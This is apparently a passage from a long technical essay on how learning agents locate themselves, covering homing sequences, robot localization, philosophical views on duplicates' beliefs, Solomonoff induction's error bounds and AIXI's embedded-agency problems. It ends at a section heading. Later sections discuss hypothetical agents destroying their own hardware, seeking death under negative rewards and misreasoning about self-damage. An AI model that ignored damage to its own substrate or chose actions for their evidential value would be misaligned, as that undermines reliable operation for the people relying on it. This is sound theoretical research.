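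Exponential convergence can still be slow, because the rate depends on the environment. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, the evidence-rate formula used for the dots gives about two tosses to reach 95% confidence. For coins at 60% and 40% it gives about 37, and for coins at 50.1% and 49.9% about 370,000. The theorem guarantees that the agent will find its place, but the time it takes has to be calculated for each environment.

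### When the agent can move

An agent that can move need not wait for the environment to give its state away. In the simplest model, the environment is a machine with n states. It responds to each move by changing state and showing an output, with no chance involved. A homing sequence is a series of moves whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in, wherever it started. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that one exists whenever every two states respond differently to some series of moves, and that it need be no longer than

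n(n − 1)/2 moves.

The bound of n(n − 1)/2 moves is easiest to see for an agent that chooses each move after seeing the responses so far. While m states are still possible, some series of at most n − m + 1 moves will make two of them respond differently, and the response rules out at least one. This takes one move when all n states are possible and may take n − 1 when two are left, so the total is at most 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2. Thomas Hibbard proved in 1961 that some machines need the full number.

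For 20 states the limit is 190 moves, though the agent lacks only 4.3 bits of information. When it needs that many moves, most of them take it to somewhere it can learn something. The dots on the screen required no such travel, since every button press produced evidence immediately.

A homing sequence need not reveal where the agent began. If a robot with no sensors moves west nine times in a corridor of ten rooms, it will know that it is in the westernmost room but not which room it started in.

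So far the agent has known the rules of its environment. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire drop that assumption in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993). Earlier methods for learning an unknown machine relied on a reset button to start each experiment from the same state, but a robot in a building has no such button. Rivest and Schapire use a homing sequence instead. Whenever two runs of the sequence give the same outputs, the learner ends in the same state and can compare what happens next. The learner doesn't need to know a homing sequence beforehand, because it can start with a guess. If two runs give the same outputs but the machine behaves differently afterward, the learner lengthens the guess by the moves that exposed the difference.

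Rivest and Schapire's method succeeds with probability 1 − δ, in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and with log(1/δ). An agent can therefore learn the map and find its place on it at the same time. But the method needs a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever the learner's model is wrong, and the time also depends on how long those counterexamples are. Rivest and Schapire can do without the teacher for machines in which no move leads from two different states to the same one.

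Counting moves also ignores distance, which matters when a robot runs on a battery. *Localizing a Robot with Minimum Travel* (1998), by Gregory Dudek, Kathleen Romanik and Sue Whitesides, considers a robot at an unknown point in a building. The robot has an accurate floor plan, a compass and a sensor that measures the distance to the walls it can see. Its first view may match several points on the plan, so it has to move until only one remains. The paper proves that finding the shortest way to do this is NP-hard. This means that no known method stays fast on every large floor plan, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

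The difficulty is in planning a short route, since the robot can find its position easily enough if it walks further. If k points match its first view, Dudek, Romanik and Whitesides give a quick method that makes it walk at most (k − 1)d, where d is the length of the shortest tour that would let it confirm its true starting point. With five candidates and a 20-metre tour, that is at most 80 metres. They also show that no strategy can guarantee a smaller multiple of d.

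### Places that give identical evidence

The compass matters more than it may seem to. Without it, a building that looks the same after half a turn contains pairs of points that no walk can tell apart. Call two such points A and B. Whatever rule the robot uses to choose its moves, that rule gives the same moves and the same views from both. For any observations o₁, …, oₙ,

P(o₁, …, oₙ | A) / P(o₁, …, oₙ | B) = 1.

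The odds between A and B therefore stay at their prior value, as with the two identical rooms and their lamps. The distinguishing information is zero, so there is no learning rate to calculate.

Travers and Crutchfield exclude such cases by requiring that states differ in some future. One machine they exclude has four states in two indistinguishable pairs. They point out that an observer can merge each pair and predict just as well with two states. A robot can do the same as long as nothing in its future depends on the difference between the merged states.

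If the robot knows that delivery crews leave 80% of robots on A's side of the building, it should give A a probability of 0.8. That probability never changes, so the robot never reaches 95%. If the crews had left 96% on that side, a robot at A would have met the 95% standard before observing anything, and its identification time would have been zero.

### What should a duplicate believe?

A robot that a crew has delivered to either point A or point B may not know which point it is at. It is uncertain about what happened in the world, so somebody else could share its uncertainty and assign the same probabilities. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty and argues that it differs from the pure kind. Suppose instead that identical robots stand at both points, with the same memories and the same view. Each may know all the facts of the world,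 including that there is one robot at A and one at B, and still not know which one it is. No process put it in one place rather than the other. This pure uncertainty arises only if nothing in the duplicates' experience differs. Almost every everyday case, such as waking up without knowing the time, is superficial. Copies of a language model running on the same input may come closer to the pure kind.

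The philosopher Adam Elga holds that duplicates of this sort should divide their confidence equally. In his best-known case, Dr Evil learns from a reliable source that someone has created a perfect duplicate of him, and that the duplicate will suffer unless it surrenders. Elga thinks Dr Evil should then be 50% confident that he is the duplicate.

Elga supports the principle with a pair of cases. In one of them, experimenters put Al and his duplicate to sleep, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and wake both. In the other they wake only one: Al if the coin landed heads, the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes alone has learnt nothing about the coin and should give heads 10%. Elga then infers that in the case where both wake, each should also give heads 10% on the supposition that either "heads, and I am Al" or "tails, and I am the duplicate" is true. Let a be the probability that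 the person gives to being Al, and assume that it does not depend on the coin. Then

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = ½.

Adlam objects to the step from one case to the other. When only one person wakes, the uncertainty is superficial, because the coin toss determined who it is. When both wake, it is pure, and if nothing constrains how they divide their confidence, the fraction above has no single correct value to match. This reply keeps her position consistent, but it assumes what Elga is trying to disprove. It also requires her to give up, for these cases, the usual idea that the probability of X given Y is the confidence one should have in X on learning Y.

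Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that an agent should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. A stronger version samples from moments of observers' lives instead. Unlike Elga's principle of indifference between duplicates, the assumption can change what an agent believes about the rest of the world. Suppose a factory flips a fair coin and builds one robot on heads or ten identical robots on tails, and a robot then learns that it was built first. Being first was certain on heads, but a random robot had only a one in ten chance of it on tails, so the robot should now be 91% confident of heads. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives extra weight in advance to worlds with more observers, which cancels this effect and returns the robot's confidence to 50%. Adlam thinks purely self-locating information should never change an agent's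 beliefs about what the world is like.

Bostrom uses bets as one argument for sampling. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in blue cells and each bets on blue at matching odds, 90 of them win. Adlam asks why one prisoner should care how many of the others win. She imagines five copies of a person who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy is fed an amount that depends on its number, and grows heavier in proportion to how much it is fed. If the copies want as many winners as possible, they should all bet that their number is 1. If they care about winnings in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10, provided that the heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest together. In general, any set of non-negative weights on the copies' winnings corresponds to a set of probabilities, so choosing the weights settles the probabilities, and there is no further fact to discover. She concludes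 that pure self-locating probabilities express how much an agent cares about each duplicate, and that being rational does not determine what to care about.

We can test this with the log loss from earlier in the story. Suppose both robots must state a probability for being at A before somebody tells them where they are. If each says ½, each loses one bit. If each says 0.9, the robot at A loses 0.15 bits and the one at B loses 3.3, an average of 1.7. Adlam can reply that averaging already assumes equal concern for both robots. But a robot that cares only about itself and wants to limit its worst possible loss also does best by saying ½, because any other answer could make it lose more than one bit. This is a practical reason for indifference that does not depend on altruism, though it still rests on a preference for limiting the worst case, which Adlam would count as one goal among others.

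Other defenders of indifference appeal to truth instead of bets. David Builes argues that none of the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, could favour one duplicate's position over another's. He adds that a person who thinks they are more likely to be at A knows that the duplicate at B thinks the same, and so must regard someone equally well informed as mistaken. Adlam answers that equal probabilities make sense for a die because its symmetry affects how it lands, which people can check by rolling it. No process places anybody in one duplicate, so the probabilities have nothing to match, and there is no reason to divide them equally among the duplicates rather than, for instance, by mass. Disagreement with the duplicate is a sign of error only if there is one right answer. The dispute seems too basic for further argument to settle, since Builes takes the absence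 of reasons to require equal confidence, while Adlam takes it to leave the agent free.

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) accepts that facts about the world do not settle what a duplicate should expect. He imagines a dying patient who has paid for a computer simulation of his brain and asks whether he will wake up in it. His doctor says there is nothing to be uncertain about, since they both know that a person will die and a computer will run. Müller thinks that people may one day face this choice and will need better guidance. He proposes a law that assigns probabilities to what an agent will experience next, based on the information that makes up the agent's present state. These probabilities do not come from counting duplicates. For example, the law implies that nobody should bet on being a "Boltzmann brain", a short-lived mind formed by random fluctuation, however many of them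 there are. Müller acknowledges that no outside observer could check such an answer, because whoever wakes in the simulation will report having woken up whether or not the patient has survived.

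## How many errors must a universal learner make before it has located itself?

A universal learner starts with less knowledge than the shuttle or the robot with a floor plan. It knows neither the laws of its world nor its own place in it, and assumes only that some computer program, perhaps using randomness, could generate its observations. The best-known method for such a learner is Solomonoff induction, which Soares used as his standard for a well-stated problem. No real computer could run it, but Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, later proved a limit on how badly it can predict. That limit also bounds the errors the learner makes while locating itself.

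### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

Each hypothesis ν (nu) is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence of observations. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(ν), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. Individual sequences also have a Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for a million 1s in a row, because a short program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

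The learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), so every extra bit halves the weight. Its probability for a run of observations x is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

which is the universal mixture. To predict the next observation, the learner compares the mixture's probabilities for the possible continuations, which amounts to updating all the weights by Bayes' law. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives another way to picture it. Feed a universal computer a program made of random coin tosses, and ask how likely its output is to begin with x. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs dominate the answer. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

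### Where the limit comes from

Let μ be the true source of the learner's observations. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms belongs to μ. The whole sum is therefore at least as large as that term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Theorists call this property dominance. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

ln[μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The probability of a run is the product of the forecasts made at each step, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the log losses. The left-hand side is therefore the learner's total log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start. This excess loss is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a bound of this kind holds on every finite sequence, including those that μ would be unlikely to produce. It therefore also holds on average.

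A second inequality turns this into a limit on errors in the probabilities themselves. Suppose that each observation is 0 or 1, that the true probability of a 1 at some step is y, and that the learner's forecast is z. Then

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − z)].

The right-hand side is the learner's expected excess loss at that step. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows, adding up all the steps gives

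total expected squared error ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit without the ½ because it counts the error on both symbols. With the ½, the total squared error for a source with a complexity of 100 bits is at most 34.7, so on average at most about 3,500 forecasts are off by ten percentage points or more, however long the learner runs.

If the source is deterministic, we can count wrong guesses directly. A learner that always guesses the more likely symbol is wrong only when it gave the actual symbol a probability of ½ or less, so each error uses up at least one bit. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that such a learner makes at most one error per bit of K(μ). Alice's two-bit allowance in Bensinger's example was a small case of this. The limit can't be much lower, because for most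 sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

When the source is partly random, even the informed forecaster keeps making errors. Suppose each forecaster guesses a symbol with the probability it assigns to that symbol. If the informed forecaster makes E errors on average, the learner makes fewer than H + √(2EH) additional errors on average, where H = K(μ) ln 2 nats. For a 100-bit source and E = 10,000, the learner makes at most about 1,250 additional errors on average.

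### Laws plus an address

The source μ generates what this particular learner observes, so it has to include a point of view as well as a world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, separates the two. One program computes the whole history of the world. A second program reads that history and prints what a single observer, such as a video camera, would record. The second program is a bridge hypothesis, since it specifies where the camera is, which way it points and what it can detect. Together they give

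K(μ) ≤ K(laws) + K(bridge | laws) + a constant,

where K(bridge | laws) is the length of the shortest program for the bridge when the laws are already available. The constant covers the instructions that join the two programs. Not knowing where it is therefore costs the learner roughly K(bridge | laws) bits at most.

Hutter estimates part of the information needed to locate a human being. He imagines a program that lists every star that has ever existed in order of creation. Picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits, the Earth from eight planets takes 3, and one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. On these figures, the bits that locate the person make up less than 1% of the description.

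The estimate is low because it assumes that the program can already recognise a star or a person in a simulation of particles and fields. Using coordinates avoids that problem, and it takes about 327 bits to specify one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history. The bridge must also convert physical events at that spot into the learner's data, and Hutter leaves this conversion out of his estimate.

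Even when a world's laws are simple, specifying a location in it can take a very long description. For example, a few lines of code can write out the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But the directions to that record are about as long as the record itself, so this "theory of everything" predicts nothing.

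Hutter's rule is to choose the pair of programs with the smallest combined length. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the laws of planetary motion, but the observer's program then has to convert the results into the view from Earth. Because the rule counts every bit equally, the change is worthwhile if it saves more bits in the laws than it adds to the bridge. Cai, the agent in the world of tiles, faced the same trade-off between simple laws and a simple bridge.

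### Sixty bits at a hundredth of a bit each

Suppose a learner knows the laws of its world but receives its data from a sensor at one of 2⁶⁰ sites, about the number of two-centimetre squares that would cover the Earth's surface. A 60-digit binary number can specify any one of these sites, so the learner needs up to 60 bits to locate itself.

At each tick a lamp at every site either flashes or stays dark. The chance of a flash is sometimes 56% and sometimes 44%, in a fixed pattern that differs from site to site as if somebody had tossed coins to choose it. A learner with no idea where it is should forecast 50% every time. One that knew its site would do better by about 0.01 bits per observation. At that rate it takes

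60 / 0.01 = 6,000 observations

for the evidence to repay the cost of the address, at which point the true site has roughly even odds against all the others combined. Going from there to 95% takes another 4.2 bits, or some 420 observations. These are averages, and luck can easily shift the time by a thousand observations in either direction.

Suppose the sensor prints its own 60-digit address instead. The learner can't predict the digits and gets about half of them wrong, but after 60 observations it knows exactly where it is. Its excess loss is about 60 bits in both cases, but the first search takes a hundred times as long. To turn a limit on loss into an identification time, we also need to know how much information each observation carries.

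### When an address is short

Some sites have addresses much shorter than 60 bits. Site number 2⁵⁹ has one, because a program can encode "2 to the power 59" more briefly than sixty arbitrary digits. A site that the laws make conspicuous, such as the hottest one, also has a short address. If the world contains only one sensor, the address of its site is only as long as a program that recognises sensors. With a thousand identical sensors, the learner needs about ten more bits to specify which one.

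There are fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one site in a thousand can have an address that short. A learner at a typical site therefore needs nearly the full number of bits to locate itself, and it starts out too confident that it is at a site with a short address.

Specifying a time also takes information, and Hutter finds the same effect there. After a long run of 1s, the universal learner gives a 0 at position n a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. It therefore gives a 0 a higher probability at position 2²⁰ than at an ordinary position nearby, because a program that breaks the pattern at a round number is shorter. Because the learner's total loss is limited, it cannot be badly wrong in this way very often.

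### What the limit leaves open

A limit on the total loss does not determine when the losses occur. If all the sites behave identically for a million ticks and then print their addresses, the learner can predict perfectly before the printing starts and still lose all 60 bits afterward. Hutter therefore warns that a bound on total loss guarantees nothing about the next observation.

After a run x of n observations, a tighter limit applies. The expected loss still to come is at most about [K(μ | x) + K(n)] ln 2, where K(μ | x) is the complexity of the source μ for someone who already has x. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* illustrates this with a stream that repeats one picture of about six million bits. The original limit allows six million bits of loss, but once the learner has seen the picture, it can expect almost no further loss. Likewise, once a learner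 has read its address off the sensor, the address no longer adds to the limit on its future loss.

Low loss also does not mean that the learner has identified its true location. Hutter says the aim is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. If two sites always produce the same data, the learner always gives more weight to the one with the shorter address, even if the learner is at the other.

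Which address is shorter depends in turn on the choice of universal computer. One computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching changes K by at most the translator's length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that compression and prediction work on any universal computer, since the number of errors changes only by a constant, but that constant can be large. Sterkenburg notes that the complexity of a particular sequence can differ by any amount between two computers. A translator of a few hundred bits would be several times longer than a 60-bit address, and someone could build a computer with a one-bit command for any chosen site. The figure of 60 bits makes sense only on a computer that does not favour particular sites.

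Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory depends on simplicity. The proof above used dominance, which requires only that the true source has some positive weight. A learner that gave each of the 2⁶⁰ sites equal weight would have a 60-bit limit without measuring the length of any program. The prior therefore determines how many bits self-location takes, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way of choosing the prior.

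A bad prior does more damage when the learner acts than when it only predicts. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. The agent doesn't explore enough to correct the bias in its prior, so the bias can last indefinitely. A passive predictor with the same prior would keep receiving data that corrected the bias.

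Finally, the limit ignores computing time, and no computer could achieve it for every computable source. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of ½ or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. The sequence is still computable, because a program can run the predictor and choose each symbol by this rule.

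Restricting the hypotheses makes the method computable, but it can lead an embedded agent to give its own existence a prior of zero. This happens to Soares's learner with limited computing power, which tests every program up to a certain length and allows each one t steps per turn. Testing them all takes more than t steps, so the world that computes the learner also needs more than t steps and is not among its hypotheses. The limit on errors therefore does not apply to this learner.

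### Does the bridge emerge unaided?

Bensinger's objection would remain even if computing power were unlimited. Every hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is linked to the learner in the same fixed way, by a program that prints what the learner will sense next. The learner can consider any computable theory of where its data come from, but it has no hypotheses about how its own computation forms part of that process. Bensinger therefore calls this kind of induction Cartesian.

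He thinks the flaw would show in AIXI's behaviour. Like the Cartesian version of Cai, AIXI would not expect an anvil to end its observations, so it might drop one on its own hardware out of curiosity. It would also have little reason to upgrade that hardware, since it doesn't regard the hardware as what does its thinking. He thinks it would not help much to include programs that stop among the hypotheses, because the instruction to stop takes extra bits, and no observation so far can favour a program that is about to stop over an equally accurate one that continues.

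Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the learner would find a bridge hypothesis without being told to look for one. If a short program computes the state of the world, the shortest program for a camera's data may compute that state, find the computer that the camera feeds, and print the bits arriving there. The last two steps form a bridge hypothesis.

The limit on loss supports this reply for the camera. If the laws and the bridge together take 20,000 bits, the learner will lose at most about 20,000 bits more than a forecaster who was given both. Whenever somebody knocks the camera and the picture tilts, hypotheses that place the camera in the room gain probability relative to those that do not. However, the bridge emerges only if it saves more bits in predicting the picture than it takes to describe. If the camera only ever points at a clock, the shortest program will probably draw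 a clock face and include no room, camera or computer.

The reply fails for the process that computes the learner. Before the anvil falls, a program that ends with the computer's destruction and a program that goes on to print darkness both fit all the data, so the odds between them do not change. After the anvil falls there are no more observations, so nothing penalizes a learner that expected darkness. The proof also assumes that the learner keeps updating correctly, which it could not do if the blow scrambled its memory. The ideal learner is not computable, so it is not among its own hypotheses, and no evidence could lead it to conclude that it exists. Bensinger's charge therefore holds for the process, the third part of self-location, but a universal learner could find its body and its place without a built-in bridge. AIXI also predicts only its observations, and predicting its own actions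 too would change the problem again.

### Weighting observers by their addresses

Since duplicates receive the same evidence, only a prior can favour one over another. A proposal called UDASSA bases that prior on program length. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption", and the idea grew out of online discussions involving Wei Dai and Hal Finney.

UDASSA treats a moment of experience as a string of data. Every program that prints the string adds 2 to the power −ℓ to its weight, where ℓ is the program's length, and an agent should reason as if its present experience were a random draw using these weights. A typical program computes a world and then picks out an observer in it, so an observer's weight is roughly

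2^(−[K(laws) + K(address | laws)]).

If one duplicate has a 12-bit address and the other a 20-bit address, each should consider itself 256 times as likely to be the first as the second. Under Elga's principle, each would consider the two equally likely.

Hutter derives similar weights from what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption. He treats all programs up to some large length L as equally likely. Adding digits that the computer never reads does not change what a program does, so a program of length l has about 2^(L−l) longer versions. A program ten bits shorter than another has about a thousand times as many versions, and therefore about a thousand times the weight. His assumption covers every location, "living or dead", so it avoids the question of who belongs in Bostrom's reference class. However, his proof deals only with the choice of world, because he simplifies it by assuming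 an observer who sees everything.

The factory that builds one robot on heads and ten on tails shows how UDASSA differs from counting observers. Suppose the single robot has a weight of 1 and each of the ten has a weight of 1/10. A robot that learns it was built first should then assign heads a probability of 91%, as Bostrom's rule implies. But "the first robot" is probably a shorter description than "the seventh robot", which would give the first robot more weight. If the first of the ten has a weight of 1/4, the probability of heads drops to 80%.

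Weights based on program length also work in an infinite world, where confidence cannot be divided equally among infinitely many duplicates. Random fluctuations that resemble a mind tend to have very long addresses, so each gets very little weight. This is consistent with Müller's advice not to bet on being one.

Dependence on the choice of universal computer is a more serious problem here than it was for prediction. In prediction, a learner with enough data eventually overcomes a poor choice, because the data keep favoring the true source over hypotheses that predict worse. No evidence ever separates duplicates, so the initial odds set by the computer are permanent, and a different computer could reverse the odds of 256 to 1. Unless there is a reason to prefer one computer, Adlam can say that choosing one is just another way of choosing how much to care about each duplicate.

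## Does a learner that predicts its own actions still learn its environment?

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, learns in rounds. In each round it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that read the actions so far and give probabilities for the percepts. Its mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

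where the a's are actions, the e's are percepts and w_ν is the prior weight of environment ν. The double bar separates what the mixture predicts from what it merely receives. To choose an action, AIXI works out the average reward that would follow each one, assuming that it will pick the best action again in every later round.

This calculation assigns no probabilities to actions. AIXI's actions are therefore never evidence for or against a hypothesis, and the question of what computes its choices does not come up. Wyeth (2025) observes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that AIXI plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

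In exchange, Solomonoff's limit on total error holds for AIXI's predictions of its percepts under any sequence of actions, even one that no program could generate. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this fact. The limit covers only the actions AIXI takes, so AIXI may stay wrong about what other actions would lead to.

### The anvil problem

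The drawback appears when the world can damage the agent. Bensinger's falling anvil appeared earlier in a 2008 blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on itself. Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes the comment and traces the problem to AIXI's definition, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action even after something has predictably destroyed the machine it runs on.

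AIXI can represent its own death in one way. Some programs in the mixture halt, or run forever without printing another percept, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimated probability that it is about to die. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death like a state that gives zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks death if rewards are all negative, because zero is then the best reward available.

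An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn how dangerous it is, and surviving can mislead it. Suppose an agent's environment has a 1% chance of killing it each round, and the agent initially gives equal weight to this environment and to a safe but otherwise identical one. Each round it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.99, so after 293 rounds it is 95% sure that it is in the safe one. Only about one agent in nineteen lasts that long, but all those that do reach this false conclusion. Only the agent's death would be evidence of the danger, and the agent can't update after it dies. An onlooker who saw one agent die could rule out the safe environment immediately.

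Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it takes, falls to zero whatever the true risk. The estimate can stay high for actions it avoids. In one example, AIXI can choose between an action that is always safe and a jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that the cliff is harmless.

Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore not inevitable. An AIXI with positive rewards will leave the anvil alone if its prior gives enough weight to "the percepts stop if the anvil falls". But Bensinger argues that programs which stop need extra bits, which is a reason to expect that weight to be low.

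### Damage that the agent survives

Experience could help more with damage that isn't fatal. Wyeth describes an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because each time it would plan to go in and behave properly.

Wyeth is less impressed by Soares's Heating Up game, in which a box destroys its prizes if the agent's thinking gives off too much heat. An approximation to AIXI that controls which computations it runs can learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns any other effect of its actions. An approximation without that control could still learn to predict the heat from similar situations. He thinks the game poses a real difficulty only if the heat makes the hardware carry out actions the agent did not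 choose.

He and Hutter devised a variant for such cases that he calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates what it would have chosen in each earlier round and uses those choices as its record of its own actions. Suppose the robot's camera shows its arm swinging left in a round where the recalculated choice was "right". Hardened AIXI attributes the mismatch to the environment, and it can learn when such mismatches happen. A few visits to a mildly radioactive room could teach it that radiation scrambles its commands, and it could then infer that a heavier dose would be worse. This works only if the early damage is visible and minor.

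### Actions as evidence

A more direct remedy is to let the agent predict its actions in the same way as everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, examines an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal mixture for the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each of its hypotheses gives probabilities to actions as well as percepts. After the latest action aₜ, the weight of a hypothesis ν is

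w_ν × ν(history, aₜ) / ξ(history, aₜ).

A hypothesis now gains weight whenever the agent does what it predicted.

Predicting its own actions can help an agent locate itself. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two warehouses that look the same. Robots in the north warehouse run software that turns left at 90% of junctions, and those in the south turn left at 30%. If the robot observes itself turning left, its probability of being in the north rises from 50% to 75%. If it is in the north, each turn provides about 0.79 nats of evidence on average, so about four turns should raise that probability to 95%. AIXI would stay at 50% because it treats its turns as inputs. A robot would also learn nothing about its location from its turns if the robots in both warehouses ran the same software.

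The same updating can distort decisions, because joint AIXI also conditions on an action while still considering it. Suppose that robots in the north get a full battery whichever way they turn, and robots in the south get nothing. The agent calculates that turning left gives a 75% chance of a full battery and turning right gives 12.5%, so it turns left, even though turning doesn't move it to another warehouse. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, the two turns are equally good. Another problem is that a robot that turns left for this reason isn't running either of the two programs in its hypotheses.

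Actions give no evidence about the environment if the prior treats the agent's program and its environment as independent, as it would if both warehouses used the same mix of software. Wyeth and Hutter show that the predictions then match AIXI's up to a constant factor. A related agent called Self-AIXI assumes this independence. Joint AIXI doesn't, so it is more general but loses AIXI's guarantee.

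### A simple world that joint AIXI can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI in what they call the simplest possible environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same bit as its percept. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept falls short of one by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, so its total log loss grows without limit. By contrast, if copying takes 20 bits to describe, AIXI's own mixture loses at most 20 bits in total on the same sequence.

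Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) gave the proof in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They wanted to know whether a universal learner could learn to label pictures when the labels follow a simple rule but the pictures follow none. Their test case was a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits are arbitrary. They remark that any child would soon see the pattern, but for six years experts had been unable to determine whether a universal learner would.

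An adversary can build the bad sequence in three steps:

1. **Write a string that the mixture expects to end.** The adversary sets a threshold of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and starts with an empty string. It runs a program that approximates the mixture's probabilities from below, so the estimates only ever rise. Whenever the estimate for the string followed by a 0 or by a 1 passes the threshold, the adversary writes the other bit. Each bit it writes gives up at least 2⁻³⁰ of the total probability, so it must stop within about a billion bits. After that, neither continuation ever passes the threshold.
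2. **Join such strings together.** The adversary repeats the first step with ever smaller thresholds and puts the strings end to end. If the thresholds shrink fast enough, the mixture becomes nearly certain, again and again, that the sequence is about to end.
3. **Double every bit.** The first bit of each pair is the action and the second is the percept. A program that prints the original string and then waits needs only a fixed number of extra bits to print the doubled string and wait between an action and its copy. The mixture therefore keeps a substantial probability on the history ending before the next percept.

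The first step works because the string is quite probable. A short program can follow the adversary's procedure with the number 30 built in, print the bits, and then wait forever for an estimate to pass the threshold. Ignoring constant factors, this gives the string a probability of about one in a thousand, while the chance that anything follows it is about two in a million.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses include the right rule for the percepts, but it also tests them on how well they predict the actions. A hypothesis under which the actions are coin tosses and the percepts copy them loses one bit of weight with every action, so after a thousand actions it has lost a thousand bits, even though it has predicted every percept correctly. A program that happens to print the history so far and then waits has lost no weight.

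Wyeth and Hutter also define another mixture that uses the same hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. They prove that it gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives. It therefore learns the copying world whatever the agent does. The failure comes from using actions to weight the hypotheses, not from having hypotheses about actions.

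### Ruling out the end

On the bad sequence, joint AIXI's error is mostly about whether there will be another percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability it gives the correct bit stays above some positive constant, and that joint AIXI can still be used to predict. Suppose it gives 30% to the correct bit, 0.1% to the wrong one and 69.9% to the history ending. Its best guess about the next bit would be right, but an agent that maximises reward would count the 69.9% as a chance of zero reward forever.

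Solomonoff proposed dividing each probability by the sum for all the symbols that could come next:

normalised ξ(b | history) = ξ(b | history) / [ξ(0 | history) + ξ(1 | history)].

In the example, this raises the probability of the correct bit from 30% to 99.7%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts any computable pattern of this kind, however the rest of the sequence behaves. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. As long as the percepts continue, the probability it assigns to the correct percept tends to 1 for every sequence of actions, including the adversary's.

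The proof considers the programs that print a wrong percept. Since the true rule is computable, a checking program can find the first mistake in any output and cut the output off there. The remaining finite string has a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is its complexity. Along any infinite history, weights of this size become negligible compared with the mixture's probability for the history. Lattimore and colleagues took this last fact from an unpublished result that Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky shared with them.

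An embedded agent's missing probability was also its estimate of its own death, so normalising makes the agent certain that another percept will come. The agent can still represent death as a special percept that repeats forever with zero reward, which Martin and colleagues show is equivalent to the missing probability for an agent that maximises reward. But it then has to learn about that percept without ever having seen it.

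### An agent outside its own hypotheses

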